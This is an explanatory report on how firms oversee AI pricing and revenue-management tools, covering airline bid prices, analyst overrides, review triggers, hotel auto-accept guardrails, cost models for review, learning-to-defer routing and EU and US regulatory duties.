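# Human oversight of AI pricing and revenue tools: flags, overrides, escalation and loss of control

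## How pricing systems and analysts share decisions

Revenue management is the practice of adjusting prices, and the number of units on sale at each price, to earn as much as possible from stock that expires, such as airline seats, which are worth nothing once the plane has left. Airlines computerised the practice early. Ken Littlewood of the British carrier BOAC developed a method in 1972 for deciding how many discounted seats to sell in advance, and American Airlines later built a related tool, according to *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, a study of one large US airline by Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2021). Hotels, car-rental firms and cruise lines work in much the same way. Retailers, lenders and wholesalers use related software for prices, discounts and stock.

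Firms that install such software usually have people monitor it. Their titles include revenue manager, pricing manager, category manager, demand planner and sometimes salesperson, but this report calls them all *analysts*. A *recommendation* is a price, discount, forecast or stock limit that the system proposes, or applies unless someone changes it. An *override* is an analyst's replacement of that value with another.

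There are too many decisions for analysts to make them all by hand. Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar (2020), in *Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems*, studied an airline that controls ticket offers for more than 6,000 departures a day. The airline still let its analysts overwrite the output of every automated step.

### From booking data to a published price

People settle a good deal about the price of an airline seat before any software runs. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, a network planning department chose the route and the capacity, and a pricing department filed a menu of possible fares with conditions, such as purchase at least 14 days ahead. The software can charge only the fares on that menu.

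The software then forecasts demand using booking data from earlier flights. Sales are a poor guide to demand because some customers found the fare class they wanted closed and either bought another or gave up, so the software first estimates what they would have bought. An optimiser uses the forecast to calculate the *bid price*, the future revenue the airline can expect to lose by selling one more seat now. A fare class stays open only while its fare exceeds the bid price, after an allowance for passengers who would have paid more but buy a cheaper fare when one is available. The traveller usually buys the cheapest class still open.

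With only two fares, Littlewood's rule gives the bid price in one line. Sell at the low fare only if

*low fare ≥ high fare × P(D ≥ x)*

where *x* is the number of seats left and *D* is the number of customers still to come who would pay the high fare. Suppose the fares are $120 and $300, with 20 seats left. If the forecast puts the chance of 20 or more high-fare customers at 50%, the bid price is $150 and the cheap class closes. An analyst then learns that a trade fair has moved to another city, and lowers the forecast. The chance falls to 30%, the bid price drops to $90, and the cheap class opens again. The analyst has cut the price on sale from $300 to $120 without touching a price.

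Real systems handle many more fares and keep repeating the calculation. The US airline's software ran it daily, and the price of a typical flight changed about nine times in the 120 days before departure.

Several checks can apply before the optimiser's price reaches the public. A *guardrail* is a fixed limit that the system may not cross on its own, such as a maximum price change in one week. A *flag* marks a recommendation for human review. The analyst can then leave the value unchanged, override it, or *escalate* the case to someone with more authority or expertise. Some firms use *routing*, which means deciding in advance whether the model or a person will handle a case. Some also require an approver to sign off before the price is published.

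Few descriptions of real firms contain all of these steps, and some firms run them informally. In a hotel, the approver may be the general manager. *Transient price setting in the era of automated systems* (Haynes and Egan, 2023) drew on 20 participants, through more than 90 hours of shadowing, 12 interviews and 8 email exchanges. In the study, general managers wanted the final sign-off on room rates even where an automated system produced them. One set a rate £45 above the system's because conversations with guests in the bar suggested they would pay extra for the brand's loyalty points.

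### What analysts change, and an airline that replaced its system

Industry systems generally let analysts override both the inputs to the calculation and its results (*Decision biases in revenue management revisited*, 2022). The airline in Schütze and colleagues' field study allowed the following.

| Step | What the software does | What analysts can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Almost nothing; people do this step | Fare classes, their conditions and their fares |
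| Forecast | Predicts demand, customers' choices between fares, and cancellations | Any of these predictions; the comparable route that supplies data for a new one |
| Optimisation | Computes bid prices, fare adjustments and overbooking limits | Any of the three; for bid prices, by a factor, a fixed amount or an upper or lower bound |
| Inventory | Opens and closes fare classes | Which classes are open on a given flight |
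| Reporting | Records offers and bookings | Which data to exclude, for instance after a strike |

The last row matters because later forecasts are based on each day's bookings. If a strike empties the planes and nobody excludes those weeks from the data, the software treats the slump as ordinary demand.

The field study followed this airline as it prepared to replace its system. One researcher worked there as an analyst intern for three months and then spent more than a year in the IT department. Another had led training events for four years. The researchers also read internal documents and interviewed four analysts.

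Under the old system, the airline divided its analysts by stage. "Forecast" analysts filed fares and adjusted the demand forecast. "Control" analysts, in a separate department, adjusted bid prices and fares and made the final decision on which classes were open, but they could not see the forecast in detail. They flagged odd availability manually by alerting the Forecast analysts, who did not always understand the optimiser's parameters. Interviewees described these exchanges as slow and often laborious.

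The new software separated the volume of demand from customers' willingness to pay, and the airline divided its analysts' jobs the same way. "Market" analysts handled fares, the forecast of customer choice and the fare adjustments. "Leg" analysts (a leg is a single flight) handled the demand level, the bid price and the final inventory. Both groups could now look at forecasts and optimiser results, so a Leg analyst who saw a strange bid price could trace it back to the demand forecast without asking another department. But when a leg had too few open classes and a sensible bid price, the Leg analyst still had to consult one or more Market analysts, because one flight serves many itineraries.

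The number of analysts stayed the same, and they kept the right to overwrite every step. Some people at the airline expected the better software to lead to fewer adjustments. Schütze and colleagues doubted it but had no figures on adjustments to test this. Their interviews cover what analysts expected of the new jobs, not how those jobs turned out. The study is good evidence of where people can intervene, but it cannot show whether their interventions earned the airline any money.

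At the US airline, analysts adjusted the demand forecast in particular. The optimiser there tended to price too low, partly because it ignored substitution between flights and partly because its calculation ignored that it would run again the next day. The revenue management department did not control the fare menu, so its analysts scaled up the forecasts instead. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that forecast demand exceeded actual bookings by 15% on average, by nearly 25% early on and by 8% close to departure.

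One department's intervention can also cancel another's. If the pricing department files a $50 sale fare when enough higher-paying customers are forecast, the optimiser allocates no seats to the fare, so none are sold at that price.

### What happens when nobody acts

Some systems recommend prices but change nothing until a manager acts. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined about 14 months of data from nine hotels that used such a system. When managers logged in, they saw each room's current price beside the recommended one, and could accept recommendations with one click or open another screen to type in a price. The old price stayed in place if they did not log in. Zara's markdown tool also left the decision to managers.

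Other systems act unless someone overrides them. At the airline Schütze and colleagues describe, the inventory software opened and closed fare classes by itself, so an analyst who went home early accepted its decisions for that evening by default.

Inattention therefore leads to opposite mistakes depending on whether the system waits for approval or acts without it. If the system waits, wrong recommendations do no harm until someone accepts them, but sound ones also go unused and prices become outdated. In the nine hotels, the recommendation for a given room and date changed about once every seven days, while the actual price changed about once every 35. If the system acts without approval, all its recommendations take effect at once, including the wrong ones. When a firm switches from waiting to acting, its analysts' job changes from approving recommendations to objecting to them in time,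 even if their screens look identical.

Many arrangements lie in between. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies let the algorithm change prices within a set range and require human approval outside it. One such setting is *auto-accept*. The limits of the range are both a guardrail on the algorithm and a flag for human review.

Public statements do not always reveal which default a firm has chosen. In 2025 Delta Air Lines was testing price recommendations from the AI company Fetcherr, which it said would help its analysts by cutting manual work and speeding up price changes. *Delta Air Lines Responds to Concerns Over AI Pricing Practices* (Wessler, 2025) quotes a letter to three senators in which the airline called the technology "a decision-support tool" under its analysts' oversight. A later letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025),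 attributed to Delta's president a plan to cover 20% of domestic ticket pricing by the end of that year and eventually all of it. Analysts can oversee a tool under either default, but the choice of default matters more as the tool covers more of the pricing.

### The four results of review

Here, a recommendation is sound if no available alternative would have been clearly better, given what the firm could have known that day. Otherwise it is wrong. An analyst then accepts or overrides each recommendation.

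| | Analyst accepts | Analyst overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound recommendation** | The right value takes effect; the review cost only time | The firm loses a good decision |
| **Wrong recommendation** | The error takes effect | The firm avoids the error, if the new value is better |

Most oversight terms are based on this table. A *false alarm* is a flag on a sound recommendation, which wastes the analyst's time and may lead to a needless override. A *missed error* is a wrong recommendation that takes effect, either because nothing flagged it or because the reviewer let it through. *Over-reliance*, or automation bias, means accepting recommendations that the analyst could and should have rejected. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error of rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results.

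The condition in the bottom right-hand cell matters because an analyst can correctly spot a bad price and still make it worse. For example, if the best price is $150 and the system proposes $140, an analyst who changes it to $180 has increased the error. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) cites earlier work in which forecast corrections on critical flights brought in significantly more revenue, provided that analysts could make them reliably.

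Firms rarely see this table filled in. What they can count is *adherence*, the share of recommendations that analysts leave unchanged or adopt. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *f* the share of sound ones that the analyst overrides, and *m* the share of wrong ones that the analyst accepts. Then

*adherence = (1 − w)(1 − f) + w × m*

Suppose two analysts each review 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One overrides those 10. The other overrides 10 sound ones and accepts all 10 errors. Both have an adherence rate of 90%, so the firm can't use the rate to tell which analyst has better judgment. A low rate is also ambiguous, since it could come from a careful analyst with a poor system or a meddlesome analyst with a good one. To tell these cases apart, the firm needs an independent way to judge which recommendations were wrong.

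That is hard to get. The forecasting analysts Schütze and colleagues interviewed said they could hardly monitor the effect of their adjustments, because nobody could say with certainty what would have happened without them. The hotel manager who added £45 had the same difficulty. When a guest pays the higher rate, the manager learns that the room could sell at that price, but learns little about how many other guests went elsewhere.

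The rate also depends on what the firm counts. In the nine hotels, when a manager changed a price that had previously matched the recommendation, the new price matched the current recommendation exactly about 84% of the time. Across all price changes, the figure was about 67%. But recommendations changed roughly five times as often as prices did, so if each new recommendation counts as a case, managers adopted fewer than one in five. At the US airline, counting overrides only at the final price would overstate agreement, because it would miss the forecasts that analysts had inflated before the system used them.

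### Loss of control in a commercial firm

A firm has lost control of its pricing when it cannot notice, stop or correct what the system does in time to prevent serious harm. In debates about advanced AI, "loss of control" often suggests a system that resists its operators, but a firm can also lose control of simple software that works exactly as its designers intended.

If a faulty data feed halves an airline's demand forecast on a Friday night and the system acts by default, bid prices fall and cheap classes open across the network. The damage depends on how the firm responds. Someone has to notice the problem before Monday and have the authority, and a working switch, to halt the updates. The firm then has to find the cause and restore sensible prices. Under the old division of labour at the airline Schütze and colleagues describe, a Control analyst could close the cheap classes, but the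 forecasting department had to make the repair. The firm may have to honour the tickets it has already sold, and the weekend's unusual bookings will feed into later forecasts unless an analyst excludes them.

A retailer can set a wrong price, or automate most of its pricing, without losing control. If it auto-accepts nearly every recommendation, it may still be able to spot a fault and reverse it within the hour. A retailer that has a person approve every price may be in more danger if that person has no way to tell a sound recommendation from a wrong one.

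## Rules that decide which recommendations need review

Reviewing 10,000 recommendations a week at 12 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, a full week's work for 50 people. Firms therefore use rules to select some recommendations for review and let the rest take effect. Each rule needs a trigger, which is the fact about a recommendation that gets it flagged.

### What sets off a review

The simplest trigger is the size of the price change. A retailer might flag any price that moves by more than 10% in a day, which would catch a misplaced decimal point or a forecast that collapsed overnight. But this rule compares each price only with the one before it, so it misses a price that falls 5% a day for ten days and ends up 40% lower. It also misses a price that should have changed but didn't. Real jumps in demand cause false alarms. Before a big concert, a hotel's analyst may get a flag on every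 room, including the ones the system has priced well.

A firm can also flag recommendations by the money at stake, for instance every one that affects more than €50,000 of revenue. Analysts then review the recommendations where a mistake could lose the most money, but they may spend the week on large accounts that the system nearly always gets right. The rule also misses small errors that share a cause. If a faulty cost file lowers the prices of 5,000 products by €2 each, and each product sells ten units, the firm loses €100,000 but only €20 on any one product. To catch such errors, the rule has to add up changes across the whole catalogue.

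Many models can estimate how uncertain a forecast is, for example by giving a range of likely sales or a chance of error. Flagging the uncertain forecasts targets likely mistakes directly, but it can miss errors in the data or assumptions because the model uses the same ones to estimate uncertainty. If a data feed drops half the real bookings, the forecast will be too low, and its range may still be narrow enough to avoid a flag.

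For that reason, some rules instead compare today's inputs with the data the model learned from and flag unfamiliar conditions, such as a new route, a product with no sales history or a booking pattern outside the usual range. These rules can miss a change in what the inputs mean. When a rival hotel closes, for example, bookings may rise but stay within the usual range, even though guests have become willing to pay far more. The flags also tend to arrive together. A strike can set off hundreds in one morning, when the analysts are busiest.

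Random sampling selects recommendations for review by chance. It is an inefficient way to find errors because most of the recommendations it selects are sound, but it can show a firm what its other triggers miss. A law can also require human oversight of a whole class of decisions, however reliable the software is.

Firms can combine triggers, for example by flagging a 10% change only when more than €5,000 depends on it. They can also train a model to decide which cases go to a person.

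### Guardrails and auto-accept in hotel software

When a recommendation breaches a guardrail, the software can hold the old price and flag the case, or it can publish the nearest price allowed. The second option can hide a fault. Suppose a fault makes the optimiser calculate €20 for a room with a floor of €90. Publishing €90 limits the loss, but an analyst checking the calendar will see a believable low-season rate and may never learn of the fault. A flag that records the original €20 would reveal it.

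Such settings are easiest for the public to see in hotel software, because vendors post their instructions online. Some hotels have had auto-accept since at least 2016. Marriott told hotels in its *Q4 2016 Revenue Management Update* (2016) that its pricing optimiser could now publish rates automatically, and that a rollout to all Marriott-branded hotels was under way. Some landlords' rent-setting software has a similar setting.

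Cloudbeds' *How to use the AI Autopilot feature* describes a fuller set of controls. Autopilot can publish new rates as often as once an hour. The hotel sets a minimum and maximum rate and the smallest price change that Autopilot will publish, and it can exclude the coming days, such as the next 7 or 30. Cloudbeds advises hotels to leave Autopilot off for the first 7 to 14 days while staff check the recommendations by hand and adjust the limits.

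A mistake in the limits can lead to wrong rates. When a hotel saves new limits, the software checks existing rates against them. New recommendations usually appear within five minutes, and Autopilot applies them at the next update. If someone types a maximum of €80 instead of €800, the software can cut rates across the hotel before anyone has approved a price. Cloudbeds therefore warns users to double-check the limits.

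Two sensible settings can also conflict. For example, a hotel might raise its price floor from €100 to €105 while its software publishes only price changes of at least €10. A room priced at €100 is now below the floor, but the software blocks the €5 correction, so the room stays on sale at €100. Cloudbeds documents this behaviour too.

When a manager overrides a rate, or clicks to accept a recommended one, the software locks that room type on that date against further automatic changes. The lock protects the manager's decision, but it also stops the software from adjusting the rate when demand changes, until someone remembers to unlock it. As a result, a manager who accepts recommendations one by one gradually turns off the automation.

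Mews, another hotel software company, lets a hotel turn auto-accept on for all upcoming dates, then off for chosen dates or for the last days before arrival. Both vendors let hotels decide by date which recommendations need review. The excluded dates are often the busiest, when a hotel loses the most money if the manager is away and the price goes out of date.

Under the settings in Prostay's *Automated pricing*, a hotel decides which pricing strategies may change rates automatically and which need approval first. No strategy may set a rate outside the floor and ceiling. Prostay calls the page for setting these limits the one "where a mistake costs real money", and warns in particular about a ceiling set too high. New dates can also lack limits. Hotelitix's *CoPilot Rate Controls* says its software manages the next 365 days and recalculates rates every 15 to 20 minutes on average. It advises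 hotels to set limits at least 400 days ahead, so that each new date already has them when the software starts managing it.

These pages are good evidence of what the settings do, but not of how many bad rates the settings stop or how many good ones they block.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review takes an analyst's time and sometimes spoils a good price, so it has to save more than that to be worthwhile. If unreviewed recommendations take effect automatically, the firm should review one when

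*p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·w·H*

where

- *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer corrects it if it is wrong
- *L* is the loss that a correction avoids
- *c* is the cost of the review
- *w* is the chance that the reviewer changes a sound recommendation for the worse
- *H* is the harm from such a change.

The left side is the expected saving. The right side is the cost of the analyst's time plus the expected damage from needless overrides.

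Suppose a firm's pricing tool makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The firm's rules flag 80 of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the 9,900 correct ones, which adds 495 false alarms. Reviewers therefore see 575 flagged recommendations, of which only 14% are wrong. If they correct 70% of the errors they see, they stop 56. The other 44 take effect, 20 because they were never flagged and 24 because a reviewer let them through.

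Suppose each correction saves €400, each review costs €10, and reviewers wrongly change one in ten sound prices, costing €100 each time.

| | Reviewers correct 70% | Reviewers correct 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 56 | 24 |
| Loss avoided | €22,400 | €9,600 |
| Cost of 575 reviews | €5,750 | €5,750 |
| Harm to sound prices | €4,950 | €4,950 |
| **Net result** | **€11,700 gain** | **€1,100 loss** |

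The flags, prices and staff costs are the same in both columns. The firm with the weaker reviewers would do better to switch off its flags and publish everything. Review breaks even at a correction rate of about 33%, and a firm that can't tell which overrides helped won't know whether its reviewers are above or below that rate.

More accurate flags can make up for weak reviewers. If the firm halves its false alarms, to 2.5% of sound recommendations, the analysts see about 328 flags instead of 575. Review then gains the firm €3,850 even if the reviewers correct only 30% of errors.

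If analysts reviewed every recommendation, they would stop 70 errors instead of 56, but the firm would lose €171,000 on the reviews. Nearly all of that loss would come from analysts spending time on sound prices and making some of them worse.

Random sampling fails the formula for the same reason, so firms have to justify it by what they learn from it. Of the 9,425 recommendations without a flag, 20 are wrong. If analysts check 500 of the unflagged recommendations at random, they will find about one error on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. One sample of that size is too small to estimate how many errors go unflagged, but weekly samples will give a fair estimate within a few months. The analysts can also record their verdicts without changing any prices, so a mistaken verdict does no harm to a sound price.

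Solving the formula for *p* gives the chance of error above which a review pays:

*p > (c + w·H) / (d·L + w·H)*

With the figures above, the threshold is 6.9% for the reviewers who correct 70% of errors and 15.4% for those who correct 30%. The worse the reviewers, the more doubtful a recommendation has to be before it is worth showing to them. A firm that responds to a pricing mistake by sending more cases to an overstretched team may be lowering its threshold when it should be raising it.

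### Chow's rule

Machine learning researchers have long studied a version of this problem with *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into categories. A classifier can either answer or abstain and pass the case on. Chow's rule, from 1970, assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and *c* to abstaining, where *c* is between 0 and 1. Under this rule, the classifier should answer only if its confidence in the most likely category is above 1 − *c*.

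With *c* at 0.2, for example, the classifier needs more than 80% confidence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether confidence exceeds this threshold, so it gives the same decision at 88% and at 96%.

Confidence above 1 − *c* is the same as a chance of error below *c*, so under Chow's rule a case goes to a person when *p* > *c*. The review formula gives the same result if the reviewer is perfect (*d* = 1 and *w* = 0) and the firm measures the review cost as a fraction of the loss. In the example that fraction is €10 out of €400, so a perfect reviewer should see every recommendation with more than a 2.5% chance of error. Reviewers who correct 70% of errors should see only those above 6.9%. If the firm used the 2.5% threshold for them, it would pay for many reviews that cost more than they save.

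Chow's rule can keep its form if the cost of abstaining includes the reviewers' own mistakes. That cost then varies from case to case, which the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) permits. The paper mainly covers rejection for numerical predictions, which is also closer to pricing because a price is usually off by some amount and seldom simply right or wrong. If the loss is the squared error, the expected loss from the best forecast equals its variance, so the case should go to a person when the variance is greater than the cost of review.

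All of this assumes that *p* is known. Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says these are impossible to know in practice.

### Wrong probabilities and too few reviewers

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often errors occur, so about 10% of the recommendations it gives a 10% chance of error turn out wrong. Suppose a firm reviews every recommendation whose estimated chance of error is above the 6.9% threshold, but the model's estimates are half the true chance. Recommendations with a true chance between 6.9% and 13.8% then go through without review, although reviewing them would have been worth the cost. If the estimates are double the true chance, the firm wastes money reviewing recommendations with a true chance between about 3.5% and 6.9%.

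A firm can correct this by comparing past probabilities with outcomes and rescaling them, if it can tell which recommendations were wrong. But rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so if the system rates a sound price as more doubtful than a wrong one, it will still do so afterwards. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which tests confidence scores for language models, notes that a strictly increasing change to the scores doesn't affect accuracy among the cases a model chooses to answer.

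Poor ranking seems to be the harder fault to fix. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measures it by comparing a classifier with an ideal one that ranks every case by its true chance of being answered correctly. The *selective classification gap* is the difference in their accuracy when both answer the same share of cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) breaks this gap into its causes and reports that rescaling does little for the part due to ranking. Richer information about each case, or a combination of different models, helped more. This work concerns classifiers in general, and it is an open question whether the same remedies would help a pricing system.

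Which fault matters more depends on staffing. A firm with enough analysts to review everything above its threshold needs accurate probabilities. If analyst hours are fixed, the firm mostly needs the right order, because analysts will work down the list until time runs out. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a formal version of this second case, Pietraszek's bounded-abstention model, which minimises cost while keeping the share of cases left unclassified below a set limit.

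Reviewing all 575 flags in the example takes 115 hours. Suppose the firm has one analyst with 40 hours, enough for 200 careful reviews. If she picks 200 flags at random, the firm gains about €4,100. If the system ranks the flags well enough to put 60 of the 80 real errors among the first 200, the firm gains €13,400. That is more than the €11,700 from reviewing all 575, because only about 5% of the remaining flags point to real errors, so reviewing the remaining flags loses money.

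She could instead rush through all 575 flags at about four minutes each. Even if rushing didn't make her spoil more prices that were already sound, she would have to correct at least 34% of the errors to beat the careful review of 200 random flags, and about 64% to beat the ranked list.

The ranking should also account for the money at stake. A recommendation with a 2% chance of error and €10,000 at stake has an expected loss of €200, so it should be reviewed before one with a 40% chance of error and €400 at stake, which has an expected loss of €160. But if the system underestimates the 2% as 1%, the first recommendation's calculated loss drops to €100 and it falls behind the second, even though the two probabilities are still in the right order. Firms with uneven stakes therefore need calibrated error probabilities even when they are short of staff.

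### When the law requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the summary of Article 14 in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Article 14 does not require anyone to check every credit score or insurance premium, and it gives no threshold for choosing which ones to check, so firms still need their own rule.

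Annex III lists the high-risk uses for software that isn't part of a regulated product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes that list as exhaustive and explains how it applies to lending and insurance.

| What the system does | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Scores a person's creditworthiness for a mortgage or ordinary consumer loan | Yes |
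| Scores the borrower and prices the loan in one integrated process | Yes |
| Only prices the loan, even with data from a credit score | No |
| Assesses risk or sets premiums for people's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Sets motor or home insurance premiums | No |
| Sets ordinary retail, hotel or airline prices | No, because the list doesn't include it |

So a lender that keeps its pricing software separate from its scoring software has a duty to oversee the score but not the interest rate. The draft also leaves out credit assessments of companies and of people seeking loans for leisure or travel. A retailer's scoring of shoppers for instalment credit may well be covered, but its shelf prices are not.

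A provider cannot avoid high-risk status just by having someone approve the system's output, because the European Commission treats human oversight as an obligation that follows from that status. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task may qualify for an exemption, but not if it profiles people.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the start date for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, also exempts most systems in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly. A lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and makes no such change could avoid Article 14 for years. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and are not binding. The final version is expected by the end of 2026, according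 to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to the privacy think tank FPF (2022), the right applies only if the decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data and has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract.

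A refused loan is a typical case under Article 22. The article does not cover a hotel rate that is the same for every visitor, because that rate involves no decision about an individual. Personalised prices are less clear because they use personal data, but paying €15 more for a room is hardly comparable to losing access to credit. Article 22 would be more likely to apply to a personalised price high enough to shut someone out of an essential service. For most retail, hotel and airline prices, it gives firms no reason to involve a person in the process.

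Guidance for American banks has even less force. In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance they had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative or agentic AI. It states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew their 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

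The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism of a model by experts who are independent of it and have enough standing to get it changed. It also recommends that banks compare a model's output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. These checks apply to the model as a whole, so a bank could follow all of them without a person ever looking at an individual loan price. The guidance does not cover retailers, hotels or airlines.

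## Assigning each case to the model or to a person

Routing assigns each case to the pricing model or to a person before there is a price to review. A second model, the *router*, can make that choice by predicting from the details of the case which would do better.

### What the router has to predict

Researchers call this *learning to defer*. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 showed how to train the predictor and the router together. In the simplest version, the aim is to keep mistakes to a minimum, whoever makes them:

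*error rate = average of [(1 − r) × A + r × B]*

Either the model or a person decides each case, and an error counts the same whichever of them makes it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the rule that minimises the share of cases decided wrongly, which is to give a case to a person when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's.

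Chow's rule, with its fixed threshold, uses only the model's confidence. Suppose the threshold is 80%. On one quote, the model has a 60% chance of being right and the salesperson has a 50% chance. On another, the model has a 90% chance and the salesperson has a 97% chance. Chow's rule assigns the first quote to the salesperson and the second to the model, so each quote goes to whichever is less likely to be right.

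To do better, the router needs the details of each past case, the right answer, and the answer the person gave. A record of the model's errors shows where the model is weak, but people may be just as weak there.

In pricing, where the right answer is seldom known, the firm can compare expected profits instead. It should give a quote to a person when

*expected profit at the person's price − cost of the person's time > expected profit at the model's price*

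The client receives only one price, so the firm has to estimate what the other would have earned.

### A metal retailer that copied its salespeople

For *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) worked with a US company that sells aluminium and a little steel to local industrial firms. The company stocks thousands of products, cuts metal to order and has no price list, so its salespeople set a price for every quote.

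The researchers built a model of each of the 17 salespeople, using 16 months of data covering 139,869 pricing decisions in total. Each model was a regression predicting the salesperson's profit margin from facts such as the order's weight, the metal's cost and market price, any cutting required, and the client's identity and buying history. The models left out whether clients had accepted the quotes, so they estimated what each salesperson usually charged, which may differ from what would have earned the most.

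In *judgmental bootstrapping*, the copy can improve on the person it imitates, even though it knows less, because it weighs the same facts the same way every time. People price similar quotes differently from one day to the next. At this company, for example, salespeople tended to cut their margins after a day when many quotes had sold.

In the experiment, a salesperson first entered a price as usual. The software then randomly assigned the quote to treatment (60% chance) or control (40% chance). For a treated quote, the salesperson received an email showing the model's price beside their own, and could accept the model's price, keep the original or enter a different one. For a control quote, the email showed only the salesperson's own price, which they could also change. The control email was needed to separate the effect of the model's price from the effect of being asked to reconsider.

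The experiment ran for eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes with 4,142 lines (a line is one product within a quote). Average profit per line was $105.11 in the treatment group and $94.16 in the control group, a gain of about 11% (p = 0.033). The gain came from extra sales, as clients accepted 50% of treated lines and 43% of control lines, with no clear difference in profit on the lines they accepted.

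Salespeople did not often follow the model. They moved their price towards its recommendation on 19.5% of treated lines, but they also moved it in that direction on 14% of control lines, where they saw no recommendation. Some told the researchers that the tool might help colleagues but that their own clients were "different".

A difference of about five percentage points in pricing behaviour does not easily explain an 11% rise in profit. Clients also accepted more of the treated lines on which the salesperson left the price alone, 52% against 45%. Part of that gap may be luck, and part may exist because clients usually accept or reject a whole quote, so a discount on one product can help to sell the others. The experiment is good evidence that showing the price helped this company, but much weaker evidence that the gain would stay near 11% over a year.

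### Simulating the router

The company would not let the models quote prices to clients directly, so nobody has tested full automation or routing on its customers. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated both, using data from 2015 and 2016.

They used the first 18 months to build new copies of the salespeople, 21 of them this time, and a *demand model* that estimates the chance of a client accepting a quote at a given price. Then they took the 11,621 quotes from the last six months and calculated the expected profit on each one, at the salesperson's actual price and at the copy's price:

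*expected profit = (price − cost) × chance of acceptance*

The router was a *random forest*, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used the characteristics of the quote and the client to predict which of the two prices had the higher expected profit, and by how much. It assigned 68% of quotes to the copies and the rest to the salespeople.

| Arrangement | Type of evidence | Profit compared with salespeople alone |
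|---|---|---|
| Salesperson sees the model's price, then decides | Randomised experiment | about 11% higher per line |
| Model prices every quote | Simulation | 4.9% higher |
| Router assigns each quote to the model or the salesperson | Simulation | 7.8% higher |

The two simulated percentages come from the working paper. The abstract of the 2024 journal version repeats the 11% and reports that routing beat both alternatives, but gives no percentages for the simulation. The working paper reports that the router beat full automation by 3.1%, although its dollar totals, $2,606,208 and $2,536,058, work out to 2.8%.

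The table does not show that advice is better than routing, because the 11% compares real profits over eight days, while the other two figures compare estimates for a different period. It is a little surprising that salespeople who mostly ignored the copies gained more than the simulation predicts from using the copies for every quote. Either chance raised the gain in the experiment or the simulation underestimates the gain from using the copies, and the data are not enough to tell which.

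The simulated gains are also doubtful because the same demand model trained the router and scored it. If the demand model overestimates the profit from a certain kind of price, the router will choose that price and its score will be inflated. At the salespeople's prices, the demand model predicted a total profit of $2,417,149, but the real figure was $2,345,479. That 3% error is slightly larger than the router's advantage over full automation, though it may well have raised all the estimates similarly.

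The simulation also leaves out the cost of the salespeople's time. The router earned about $70,000 more than full automation by sending 3,771 quotes to people, or roughly $19 for each of those quotes. If pricing an unusual order by hand costs more than that in staff time, the company would do better to let the model price everything.

### The quotes that went to people

Salespeople did better than their copies on unusual orders, meaning those with several products or with very high or very low weights or costs per pound. This fits how the copies work, since a regression has plenty of past examples of ordinary orders but has to extend a pattern beyond most of its data for an extreme one. Similarly, in the experiment, seeing the model's price raised profit on accepted lines by less when its prediction was less certain.

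Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), a summary of the research with comments from Netzer, adds that orders from new customers benefit from a salesperson. The working paper gives this less support, because in its breakdown of the simulated profits, how recently or how often a client had asked for quotes made no clear difference.

The gains also depended on the salesperson's expertise. The company's chief executive sorted 18 of the 21 salespeople into a more expert group and a less expert group. Replacing salespeople with their copies raised expected profit by $14.85 per quote in the less expert group and $5.21 in the more expert group. Routing then added $3.42 per quote in the less expert group and $9.17 in the more expert group. A router trained on the average salesperson would probably send too many quotes to less expert salespeople and too few to more expert ones.

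The researchers also tried a simpler rule, which used the salesperson's price when it was far from the copy's and the copy's price when the two were close. They reasoned that a large departure reflects real knowledge. Expected profit rose by 6.7%, nearly as much as with the random forest. But the rule requires a salesperson to price every quote first, so it saves no labour.

### Information the router lacks

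A router can use only what the firm has recorded. Suppose two clients with identical buying histories each ask for 200 lb of the same aluminium bar. One mentions on the phone that a machine has broken down and the order is urgent. The salesperson could charge that client more, but the router has the same data on both clients and sends both requests to the model.

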